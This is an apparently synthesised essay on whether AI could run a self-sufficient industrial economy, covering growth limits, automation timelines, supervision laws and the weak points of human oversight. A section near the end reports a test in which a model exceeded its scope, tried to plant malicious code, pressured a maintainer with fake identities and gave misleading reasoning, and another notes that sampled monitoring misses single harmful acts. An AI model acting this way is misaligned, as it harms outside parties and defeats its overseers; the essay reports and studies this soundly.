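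Heat limits growth whatever materials the economy uses, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, point out that solar and wind power redirect heat the Earth already receives, whereas fossil and nuclear power add new heat. The world now uses about 18 terawatts. If energy use grew in step with the economy, seven doublings would bring it to 2,300 terawatts, or 4.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. If nuclear power supplied that energy, the heat would warm the planet slightly more than doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would. At Binder's rate, seven doublings would take a little over eight years.

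Solar power leaves more room for growth, though dark panels absorb more heat than the pale desert they might cover. Davidson and Hadshar's figure of 5 per cent of sunlight is about 10,000 terawatts, enough for 100 trillion robots that each use as much power as a human body. Energy use would reach that level after about nine doublings, or 11 years at Binder's rate. Growth at this rate could therefore transform the economy, but it couldn't last much more than a decade on Earth.

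### Could chips hold everything back?

Averages over whole industries can hide one product that is unusually hard to make. If every robot needs a certain chip, the number of robots can't grow faster than the supply of that chip, however fast the rest of the electronics industry grows. But broad categories don't always make growth look too fast. Binder's 71-industry table gives a slightly lower growth rate than the detailed one.

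A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that the most advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, because doubling their output every year could be very hard with current technology. Binder replied that chip plants are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that it could make up for long lead times by expanding the industry. He conceded that a larger sector in his tables might be hiding the problem. The reader questioned whether extra spending could expand such a complex industry fast enough, and said chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling even if they weren't at the first. Someone else suggested that older kinds of chips would be much easier to scale up.

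Binder's reply works in principle, but it would place heavy demands on suppliers. If plants take *L* years to build and the economy grows at rate *g*, there must be e^(*gL*) − 1 plants under construction for every one in operation. With a growth rate of 0.59 a year and a construction time of three years, that is almost five. All of them would need lithography machines, so ASML would have to expand well before the chip plants did, and Zeiss before ASML.

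The data may also make chips look easier to produce than they are. The figures for buildings and equipment cover only about 70 broad groups of industries, and Binder gives each detailed industry the average for its group. A chip plant therefore counts as a typical electronics factory, although it needs far more expensive equipment than most. The tables also describe American production in 2017, while the leading AI chips come mostly from Taiwan.

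Two studies of chipmaking are more pessimistic, but they don't assume full automation. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that a shortage of skilled people will probably keep the total computing capacity from new chips below 10³⁶ operations by 2034. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that chip production might not grow much faster even if an AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed. Both results are reasons to expect slow growth while people still build and run the plants. They are less relevant to an economy in which robots do that work, though long construction times would remain.

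Chips could easily delay the first few doublings. Whether they would limit growth for longer depends partly on how well robots and AI could run on older chips.

### Who would buy it all?

Binder's fastest rates assume that an economy reinvests everything. If people consumed half of the output, he estimates that it would double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services they received. Economists often model the choice between consuming and investing with the formula

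growth rate = (*g* − *ρ*)/*η*

where *g* is the maximum growth rate, *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Survey answers from more than 200 economists put *η* at 1.35 on average. With *g* at 0.59 and *ρ* near zero, the economy would grow at 0.44 a year and double in about 19 months. People who feared that a war or an AI disaster might wipe out their savings would have a higher *ρ* and invest less.

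Another reader of Binder's series argued that as long as people stay in control, production can grow only as fast as their wants, and asked, "who is buying a car every other day?" One reply compared full automation to building automated factories on an alien planet, where growth doesn't depend on whether the native animals want the products. Another suggested that people might use the output for an arms race or for remaking the world to fit their ideology. The reader thought these were special cases, not a natural extension of today's economy.

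Demand is unlikely to run out in the first few doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Beyond that, a lack of demand is more likely to limit growth, because owners would need some reason to keep building machines that make machines.

Competition could give countries a reason to reinvest their output. Suppose two equal countries can each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year if they reinvest everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first will have more than twice the output of the second after two years. A self-sufficient AI would not need buyers for what it produces.

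### The condition behind every rate

All of Binder's rates assume that machines can already do all the work. Vasco Grilo makes this criticism in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), where he introduces a podcast interview with Binder. He writes that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Input-output tables record how much steel and electricity a transformer factory uses, but not whether a robot could run it.

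Binder accepts that the calculation is conditional on full automation. He thinks economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and he grants that they may be right. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments for and against AI making the economy grow ten times as fast as it does now. It concludes that such growth is plausible but that high confidence is unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how much physical bottlenecks would limit it.

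Even if only a few tasks still needed people, the supply of workers could again limit how fast the economy grows, although Binder expects that people freed from other jobs could fill such gaps for a while.

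## The view that some work will keep needing people

Lee expects the last few human tasks to survive for decades. In his debate with Cotra, he describes machines taking over 95 to 99 per cent of a job, an employer hiring somebody to do the rest, and this arrangement then expanding. For example, a lorry drives itself to a warehouse, where a person unloads it. A robot bolted to the floor assembles parts that a person places beside it, and that person repairs the robot when it breaks. Output could grow enormously this way, but each expansion would require more people as well as more machines, so an AI that relied on such an economy would not be self-sufficient.

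### Why machines might stop at 99 per cent

Lee's argument is partly about cost. He says a simple machine can already do about 90 per cent of the work in most tasks, and is cheaper, tougher and easier to repair than a humanoid. Replacing the person who carries the parts would take a far more complicated robot and save little money. This is a good reason to expect companies to keep some staff, but it doesn't show that no machine could carry the parts, and an AI trying to do without people might pay the extra cost.

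He also thinks the last part of automation is unpredictable. Ten years ago, Waymo's driverless cars handled about 99 per cent of cases correctly, and observers tried to work out when they would reach 99.99 per cent. That meant removing 99 of every 100 remaining failures, and engineers seldom see rare failures, so studying them is slow. Waymo did get its cars to work, so the example is better evidence that the last tasks take a long time to automate than that they will always need people.

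The leftover tasks are also scattered, so Lee's mine in Chile needs someone on site. Suppose a mine takes 20 people per shift and machines take over 99 per cent of their work. The rest would fill a fifth of one person's time, but if it can't wait, someone still has to be there on every shift, so the mine cuts its staff by 95 per cent instead of 99. Covering one post around the clock takes just over four people working 40 hours a week, so 100,000 such sites would need more than 400,000 people.

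Bigger sites would help, because one person could cover more machines. Travelling crews would also help where a fault can wait a day or two. An AI designing its own industry could put its factories close together, but its mines would still have to be where the ore is.

### How far could output grow?

Suppose people do all the work at first, and machines then take over all but a share *s* of it. If everyone displaced moves to the remaining tasks, those tasks will have 1/*s* times as many workers, and output can rise 1/*s*-fold before workers run short. That is a 20-fold rise if people must still do 5 per cent of the work, and a 100-fold rise if they must do 1 per cent.

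This calculation assumes that each unit of output always takes the same amount of human work. In practice, machines can often make up for a shortage of people. A plant with too few repairers can keep a spare next to every machine, so that production continues while the broken one waits. Economists allow for this with a formula:

*Y* = (*s* · *H*^ρ + (1 − *s*) · *M*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is output, *H* is human effort on the remaining tasks, and *M* is what the machines contribute. All three start at 1. The exponent ρ measures how easily machines can make up for missing people. When ρ is negative, both inputs are essential, and as *M* grows without limit, *M*^ρ goes to zero and output approaches *s*^(1/ρ) · *H*.

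The table gives this limit with *H* held at 1. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ.

| ρ | σ | Limit if people must do 5% | Limit if people must do 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.33 | 0.3 | 3.6 times | 7.2 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 20 times | 100 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 400 times | 10,000 times |
| 0 or more | 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

Economists who agree about which tasks will stay human could therefore still disagree a hundredfold about how large the economy can become, and the data don't settle the matter. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use σ = 0.3, the average from a review of many studies, but also cite estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. At 0.7, the limit for 5 per cent would be more than 1,000 times. These studies measure how well capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti argue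 that σ between individual tasks must be lower, which favours the smaller limits.

It would be hard to tell from early growth which of the larger limits applied. If machines' contribution rose tenfold with *s* at 5 per cent, output would rise 6.9-fold with ρ at −1 and 8.1-fold with ρ at −0.5, although the limits would be 20 and 400 times the original output. With σ at 0.3, output would rise 3.5-fold and would already have almost stopped growing.

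The table doesn't account for workers moving into the remaining tasks, which the 1/*s* calculation relies on. The limit is proportional to *H*, so if 20 times as many people did those tasks, the lowest figure for 5 per cent would rise from 3.6 to 72. How much the last tasks limit growth therefore depends on how easily people can retrain and relocate, as well as on the machines.

None of these limits affects whether a machine economy could be self-sufficient, because whenever ρ is negative, output falls to zero if *H* does. A machine economy could be 400 times the size of today's and still fail Cotra's dropped-dead test. An economy that reached the 20-fold limit in the 1/*s* calculation would have its entire workforce doing the last 5 per cent, so its machines would depend on more people than before.

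### Weak links

Economists call tasks that hold back everything else weak links. The related O-ring theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The idea also explains why industries that improve quickly can shrink as a share of the economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that this happened to farming and manufacturing because they became so productive. Spending shifts to whatever has not become cheaper, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. They write that growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

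Computers are one example. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Jones and Tonetti add that computers' share of American business income fell from a peak of 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent recently. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown as it became cheaper.

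By the same reasoning, making software free and unlimited would raise output by only about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay. Jones and Tonetti also consider a case in which AI does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. Output would then rise by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3.

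That figure assumes nothing else changes, so the office workers don't take up other jobs and the AI doesn't operate any robots. If Binder is right that an AI able to do all remote work could also control machines, the other two-thirds of the economy would change too. A superhuman AI would by definition also be better than people at deciding which hypothesis to test, which is Jones's example of a weak link. Any weak links that held it back would have to be physical, or tasks that people insisted on keeping.

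Jones and Tonetti studied how automation has affected growth so far by asking an AI model to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate when machines took them over. Across American business, the automated share of tasks rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. They calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, but their machines had kept improving, at least 87 per cent of the growth in productivity would have been lost. Better machines alone would have added little because the tasks that people still did would have limited the gains.

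They then project two futures. If automation continues as it has in business generally, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13 per cent higher than they would be if growth stayed at its present rate. If every industry instead improves as fast as computer manufacturing has, growth is nearly 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks must always be done by people. Infinite income is possible in the model because it has no physical limits, but the result still shows that if machines eventually take over all the weak links, those links would delay explosive growth but not prevent it.

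Jones and Tonetti simulated the slower future twice, once with 3 per cent of tasks staying human forever and once with every task eventually automated. The two growth paths look the same for the next 75 years, so in that future, watching growth would not settle the argument within that time.

Their examples of work likely to need people for decades are comforting a confused patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Of these, only rewiring would matter much to an AI's production infrastructure. A task can be essential to the economy people want without being essential to making chips. Binder makes the same point about doctors, lawyers and babysitters. The share of work that limits GDP could therefore stay well above the share that limits machine production.

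### Would the last tasks be automated in time?

Binder accepts that some tasks may be hard to automate at first, but uses the 1/*s* calculation to argue that this hardly matters. If people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, and by then "we will probably have worked out how to automate those final tasks".

At his own growth rates, a 20-fold increase, or 4.3 doublings, would take a little over five years if each doubling took 1.2 years. It would take about 12 years if growth started from today's mix of industries and half of output were reinvested, because the first doubling would take 4.3 years, the second 2.3 and each later one about 2.2. Inventors would therefore have between five and twelve years to deal with the last 5 per cent.

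Automation has historically been far too slow to sustain output that doubles every 1.2 years. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share of tasks that people still do has shrunk by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1950, which halves it every 40 years. At that pace, a 5 per cent share would shrink only to about 4 per cent in 12 years. Once output had grown by the 20-fold that a 5 per cent share allows, the share would have to halve each time output doubled. The remaining tasks would then have to be automated more than 30 times as fast as in the past.

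A superhuman AI might manage without people. The historical figure includes decades when machines could have done a task but cost more than the workers. In a worldwide shortage of workers, almost any replacement would be worth buying. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti's model because it assumes new ideas are spread evenly across all tasks, when companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model, since AI labour can grow much faster than the human population. An economy with millions of AI engineers could assign thousands of them to a single bottleneck, such as a difficult cable joint.

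On the other hand, the tasks left until last are likely to be left because they are hard to automate. Some may need robot hands that nobody can yet build, or know-how that nobody has written down. Even with many AI engineers, durability tests could still take years. Binder's growth estimates were also persuasive because they only involved copying today's factories, which needs no new technology, whereas his reply relies on inventing machines for tasks that today's can't do.

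People freed from other work may also lack the skills the economy needs. A redundant accountant could probably learn to unload lorries within a week, but not to service a lithography machine. This problem matters much less if AI can coach people through skilled work by earpiece, as Cotra suggests. Binder's reply seems strong for simple leftover tasks, but a shortage of rare skills could begin long before output had grown 20-fold.

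### Writing code and releasing software

Software development is an early example of AI speeding up one part of a production process. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, then compared their work over the following 30 weeks.

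The cumulative effects shrink with each step towards a finished product. With all the tools combined, developers changed about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases. App stores received more new apps, but people's total use of new apps did not rise.

The researchers explain this as a chain of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with human effort. Somebody has to review the code, fit it into the project, test it and decide it is ready. Their best-fitting estimate of σ is 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. With their other estimates, even unlimited output from one stage would raise the next stage's output by only about 59 per cent.

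The 30 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. It combines the effects of autocomplete and of agents that work alongside a developer. The researchers could not measure the effect of fully autonomous agents on releases, because those agents can't publish a release. Developers who adopted interactive Claude Code released 29 per cent more software, while those who adopted OpenAI's Codex released hardly any more. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and it can't measure quality directly.

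According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), programmers published 16.46 million commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, but that count doesn't measure how much more usable software resulted. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) interprets Demirer and colleagues' results as showing that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to checking it. It also cites a 2025 survey in which organisations that used more AI delivered software faster but less reliably.

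The bottleneck can move again, because reviewing code is cognitive work that a superhuman AI should be able to do. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that companies could shift staff to the later stages and use AI to relieve bottlenecks there too. Shifting staff in this way is the same reallocation of workers that allows growth in the 1/*s* calculation.

Factories have similar stages. An AI might design 20 new pumps in a day, but a person or machine still has to build prototypes, test them and fit the pumps into a working plant. The study is good evidence that speeding up design would speed up production by much less, but weaker evidence that the later stages will always need people. The lack of extra app users is even less relevant, since an AI producing for itself would not have to find customers.

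### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a broader version of this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the economy over decades, as organisations find uses for it and rearrange their work around it, and that people can remain in control. They use the word for important technologies too, such as electricity and the internet. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of directing and checking AI.

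Electricity is the usual precedent. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned their buildings, a shift that took about four decades.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra in Asterisk, Narayanan explains why more intelligence might not remove the delay. An AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but much of that learning has to happen on real tasks in real organisations. Developers have to wait for the cases to occur, and customers may not want to be test subjects for a system that still makes mistakes.

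This argument applies well to chip plants and power grids, where mistakes are expensive and rare faults matter. It would be somewhat weaker if AI ran thousands of similar plants, because the AI could use what it learned from a fault at one plant to help run the others. A machine economy would also have no reluctant customers to slow adoption. Binder expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, because they could adapt to existing workplaces. He thinks slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at worst. But his comparison assumes that the workers already have the necessary skills, and Narayanan argues that AI would have to learn many of them on the job.

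The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast is much smaller than the others because it covers much less. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on each. About 20 per cent of tasks were exposed to AI, and he assumed companies could profitably automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. With an average saving of about 14 per cent, productivity would rise by roughly 0.7 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

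The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs cover early language models and computer vision as aids in existing jobs. They leave out robots that take over physical work, AI that invents new methods, and most of the improvement in models since then. Binder objects that the estimate in effect holds AI's abilities at their 2023 level. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times his estimate. Both figures are forecasts of AI's effects over about a decade, so they are weak evidence about what a superhuman AI could eventually do.

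### Does lasting repair need biology?

Lee also suggests that machines of steel and plastic may never match some of the human body's abilities. A cut finger heals by itself, and a worker can use the same hands for 30 years. Engineers have built aircraft that outperform birds in many ways, but they are nowhere near building something that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. If a hand that repairs itself needs living cells or something like them, developing the technology could take decades, even with very capable AI.

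Cotra thinks this could just as easily make self-sufficiency come sooner. A superhuman AI might direct people and robots in laboratory research and create small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. It could then skip much of the work of scaling up production of humanoid robots. Lee agrees that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but doubts it would be quick.

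Neither of them shows that self-sufficiency needs self-healing machines. A factory can replace a robot's worn finger instead of healing it, and robots that can't repair themselves can repair each other. Healing would make robots last longer, but so could cheap spare parts. The biological route is also the hardest to forecast, because it depends on discoveries rather than on production that anyone can track.

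### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra, who in January 2026 called self-sufficient AI plausible within five to ten years, now thinks it is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 per cent. The economists' growth projections also show how widely expectations differ. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

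| Forecaster | Event | Date, counting from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not by 2036 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% by 2046; median 2076; 10–20% never |
| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30% a year | By 2040 |
| Jones and Tonetti, all industries like computers | Growth of nearly 10% a year | 2040 |
| Jones and Tonetti, automation as in the past | Growth of 2.5% a year | 2075 |

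Cotra's date leaves little time to automate factories. In her Planned Obsolescence post on adequacy, parity and supremacy, she expects AIs to be able to make some progress in AI research on their own within a couple of years. Parity might take a couple more years, and supremacy another year after that. If these steps take about five years, about five more would remain to automate mines, chip plants and power stations. But she expects the automation of physical work to proceed in parallel, so it would already be under way by then.

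Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a robot with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable ones. If that is right, Cotra's timetable would need the first such robot almost immediately, unless far fewer were enough. She envisions millions of bodies for an AI population of reasonable size. About 16,000 humanoids were produced in 2025, and annual production would pass 10 million after a little over nine doublings. Denain and Rivière infer from comparable products that output of a mature design might double every 10 to 16 months. At that rate, reaching 10 million a year would take about 8 to 12 years. Production on that scale by the mid-2030s is conceivable, but only if demand keeps up and the robots are useful.

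Cotra and Lee largely agree about what to watch. Cotra would like graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies make. If general-purpose robot control stagnated completely over the next two or three years, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Lee would look at the robots' number and abilities, but above all at their cost and how easy they are to repair. He would take a rapid rise in the number of robots as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were mediocre.

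This year's jump in humanoid robot shipments strengthens Cotra's case if we consider only the number shipped. But Lee's test is whether robots are cheap and reliable enough to replace workers, and few of the new ones do factory work.

Lee and Cotra disagree about what it would mean if robotics advanced quickly but humanoids stayed rare. Lee treats the spread of humanoids as an early sign that people are no longer essential. If companies bought mainly specialised machines, he would conclude that people were still needed for the tasks those machines didn't cover. Cotra thinks specialised machines could also take over most of the work, so she would rather track how many people the AI production chain needs.

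Cotra's measure would distinguish their two futures more directly if someone compared it with output. In Lee's future, a chip industry that doubled its output would need more people in total, even if each chip took less human work. In Cotra's, the total would fall as output rose, and it would have to fall at mines and small suppliers as well as big chip plants.

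## Whether people would leave such a system unattended

Cotra's measure is the number of people AI production needs, which could differ from the number it employs. A power station's owner might keep a crew there even if the station could run for years without one. The owner might also send the crew home, rightly or wrongly believing that the station can run without them. Or the AI running the station might lock the crew out against the owner's wishes.

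Evidence about robots, chips and long-running management can only help show whether the system needs people. Whether its owner would remove them depends on law, profit and trust, and whether the AI would exclude them depends on its goals and on how much people have let it control. People can remain in place long after a system is able to run without them. London's Victoria line has had automatic trains since it opened in 1968, but every train still has an operator in the cab to work the doors and take over if something goes wrong.

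### Reasons to keep people who add no output

Liability is one reason a company might keep someone on site. An AI can't pay damages or go to prison, so courts and insurers look for a person or company to hold responsible. The company could accept that responsibility without anyone on site, but it may prefer to have an employee to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an employee a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment.

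People can also provide security, because an intruder can't control them through the plant's software. Someone who took over the AI in a chip plant could both change its settings and silence its alarms, but couldn't stop a technician from closing a valve by hand. However, people take bribes and open malicious attachments, so a plant with no staff gives intruders fewer ways in.

The need for people to set and correct the system's goals is harder to remove. A superhuman AI could work out how to double a chip plant's output, but that wouldn't settle whether the owners still wanted more chips, or whether a town downstream should lose its water to make them. People also change their minds once they see what they have asked for. A board that met once a quarter could make these decisions without anyone on the factory floor, provided that it got honest reports and the AI obeyed it.

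Binder notes that rulers funded by oil instead of taxes can already ignore their people, and warns that full automation could put every state in that position. Citizens therefore have reason to want people working in the power stations and arms factories, because workers can refuse an order. A ruler who fears a strike or a mutiny has the same reason to remove them.

### Laws that require a supervisor

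Several laws already require people to supervise automated systems, though not always on site. The broadest is the EU AI Act's *Article 14*, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

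These requirements don't apply yet. An amendment this year postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late, according to *AI Act*, a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including safety components in electricity, gas and water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own EU safety laws. An AI that designed chips or ordered spare parts would probably fall outside these rules.

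Since 2021, Germany has allowed driverless vehicles to run in approved areas if a person called the technical supervisor can switch them off and authorise manoeuvres remotely. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, because the vehicle must detect when it reaches its limits and stop safely.

American reactor rules show how such requirements can loosen as machines improve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a minimum number of licensed operators for every shift in 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Before the accident, a plant needed only one operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). The 1983 rule still covers existing plants, though *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC wants to revise its regulations for them too.

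A newer, optional set of rules, Part 53, lets a company propose its own minimum. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a class of plants under Part 53 whose safety in an accident doesn't rely on human action. Even these need licensed operators to monitor them continually. The operators must be able to shut a reactor down at once "from their location", according to *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* in the eCFR, the online federal code. That location could be a control room that serves several sites. The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* already allows either an operator or an automatic system to refuse an unsafe demand from the grid to change a reactor's output.

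The NRC has proposed a rule that would allow microreactors to be operated off-site and even autonomously. The law firm Pillsbury dates the proposal to 1 May 2026, and Power Magazine reports that it could let one licensed operator oversee a whole fleet. If the NRC adopts it, the legal minimum staffing for some reactors will fall from a control-room crew to one operator shared with other reactors.

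### Bainbridge's ironies

A person put in charge of an automated system may not be able to cope when something goes wrong. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of automated plants leave operators with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operators spend most of their time watching, but even a motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. When something does happen, it is likely to be unusual, and the operators must handle it with skills that have faded for lack of practice.

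Suppose a production line stops every four hours. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year deals with 450 stops. If better automation means the line needs a person only once every 800 hours, the same worker deals with about two stops a year, and those are the most unusual ones.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training. She also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it manually, which later generations can't be expected to have. Much of the know-how in chip plants is unwritten, so within one generation people could lose the ability to take over.

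When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, for example, the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

A supervisor can also be missing without anyone noticing. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* reports that in October 1993 the only senior operator in the control room at the Byron nuclear station left to look into an equipment problem while one of the two reactors was at full power. For about 22 minutes, the control room had fewer staff than the law required, and the remaining operators didn't realise it until a colleague contacted them to ask for the senior engineer.

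### Would the supervision be real?

Supervising a superhuman AI would be harder still, because people couldn't keep up with it or fully follow its reasons. Bainbridge found the same problem with much simpler machines, since companies give a job to a computer when it decides better or faster than the operator. The operator then can't check each decision in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

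Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic as the amount of code has grown, and an automated reviewer running on Claude now reads proposed changes. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site, but using it means that one Claude model often checks another's work.

Supervisors could instead check a random sample of an AI's decisions, which is a good way to find repeated harmful behaviour but a poor way to prevent a single disaster. If they check 1 per cent of decisions and always recognise a harmful one, they have a 1 per cent chance of catching any single harmful decision. If the AI does the same harmful thing *n* times, their chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 100 repetitions and 95 per cent for 300. If they recognise only half of the harmful decisions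 they see, the chance for 100 repetitions falls to 39 per cent.

People could leave valve settings and schedules to the AI but insist on approving in advance whatever is hard to undo, such as a new plant or a change to the AI itself. This would be easier in physical production than in software. A chip plant takes years to build, so a month for inspection adds relatively little delay. The inspectors would still have to understand what they were approving, and for a design far beyond human engineering they might have to rely on tests or on another AI.

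A stop button also gives less control than it seems to. Pressing it does little harm when an AI runs one warehouse. If the AI ran a country's power stations and food supply, and nobody remembered how to run them without it, stopping it could do as much harm as the fault that made people want to stop it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a critic who complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is watching.

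### An AI that attacked a stranger's software

How much supervision matters depends on what an AI does without it. Some of the best evidence comes from an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI gave several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the test's intended scope in nine of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

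AISI found no resulting harm, and the conditions were unusual because the safeguards against hacking were off and errors in the instructions sometimes made the task look impossible to do legitimately. But managers also face targets they can't meet honestly, and an AI told to keep a chip plant running through a shortage of parts might deceive a supplier in much the same way. The activity began on 25 July, three days before a security alert led staff to it. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

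Asking the AI whether its plan is safe may not help. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Its reasoning often gave invalid grounds for treating the targets as simulated, which could mislead anyone monitoring that reasoning. Other models had the same faults to a lesser extent. AISI (2026) points out that such failures matter beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

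None of these models is superhuman, so the incident is evidence about leaving current AI unattended. A more capable AI might respect its limits better, or it might only be harder to catch when it exceeds them.

### What companies and lawmakers propose

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that people should stay in charge. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development, because its values or beliefs might be mistaken. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, also makes them subject to human oversight. Both documents concern how models behave, and neither requires factory owners who use those models to keep any human staff.

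Anthropic and OpenAI are giving AI more of their own work. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that by September Claude was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning it could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" the same month. Several AI executives had just joined a call to slow down. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, said that fully autonomous self-improvement was probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was calmer, noting that developers have used old models to help make new ones for years.

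Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did too. It thinks stopping alone would achieve much less, because another company would take the lead.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. If the full bill became law, nobody could legally build such a system in the United States, whether or not people attended it.

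### Would someone always say yes?

Binder expects such bans to fail because construction would move elsewhere. He argues that if the United States holds back, China gains a far larger industrial base, and that even an agreement between the two would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the machines. Countries would be strongly tempted to build, since a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years, partly because the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology.

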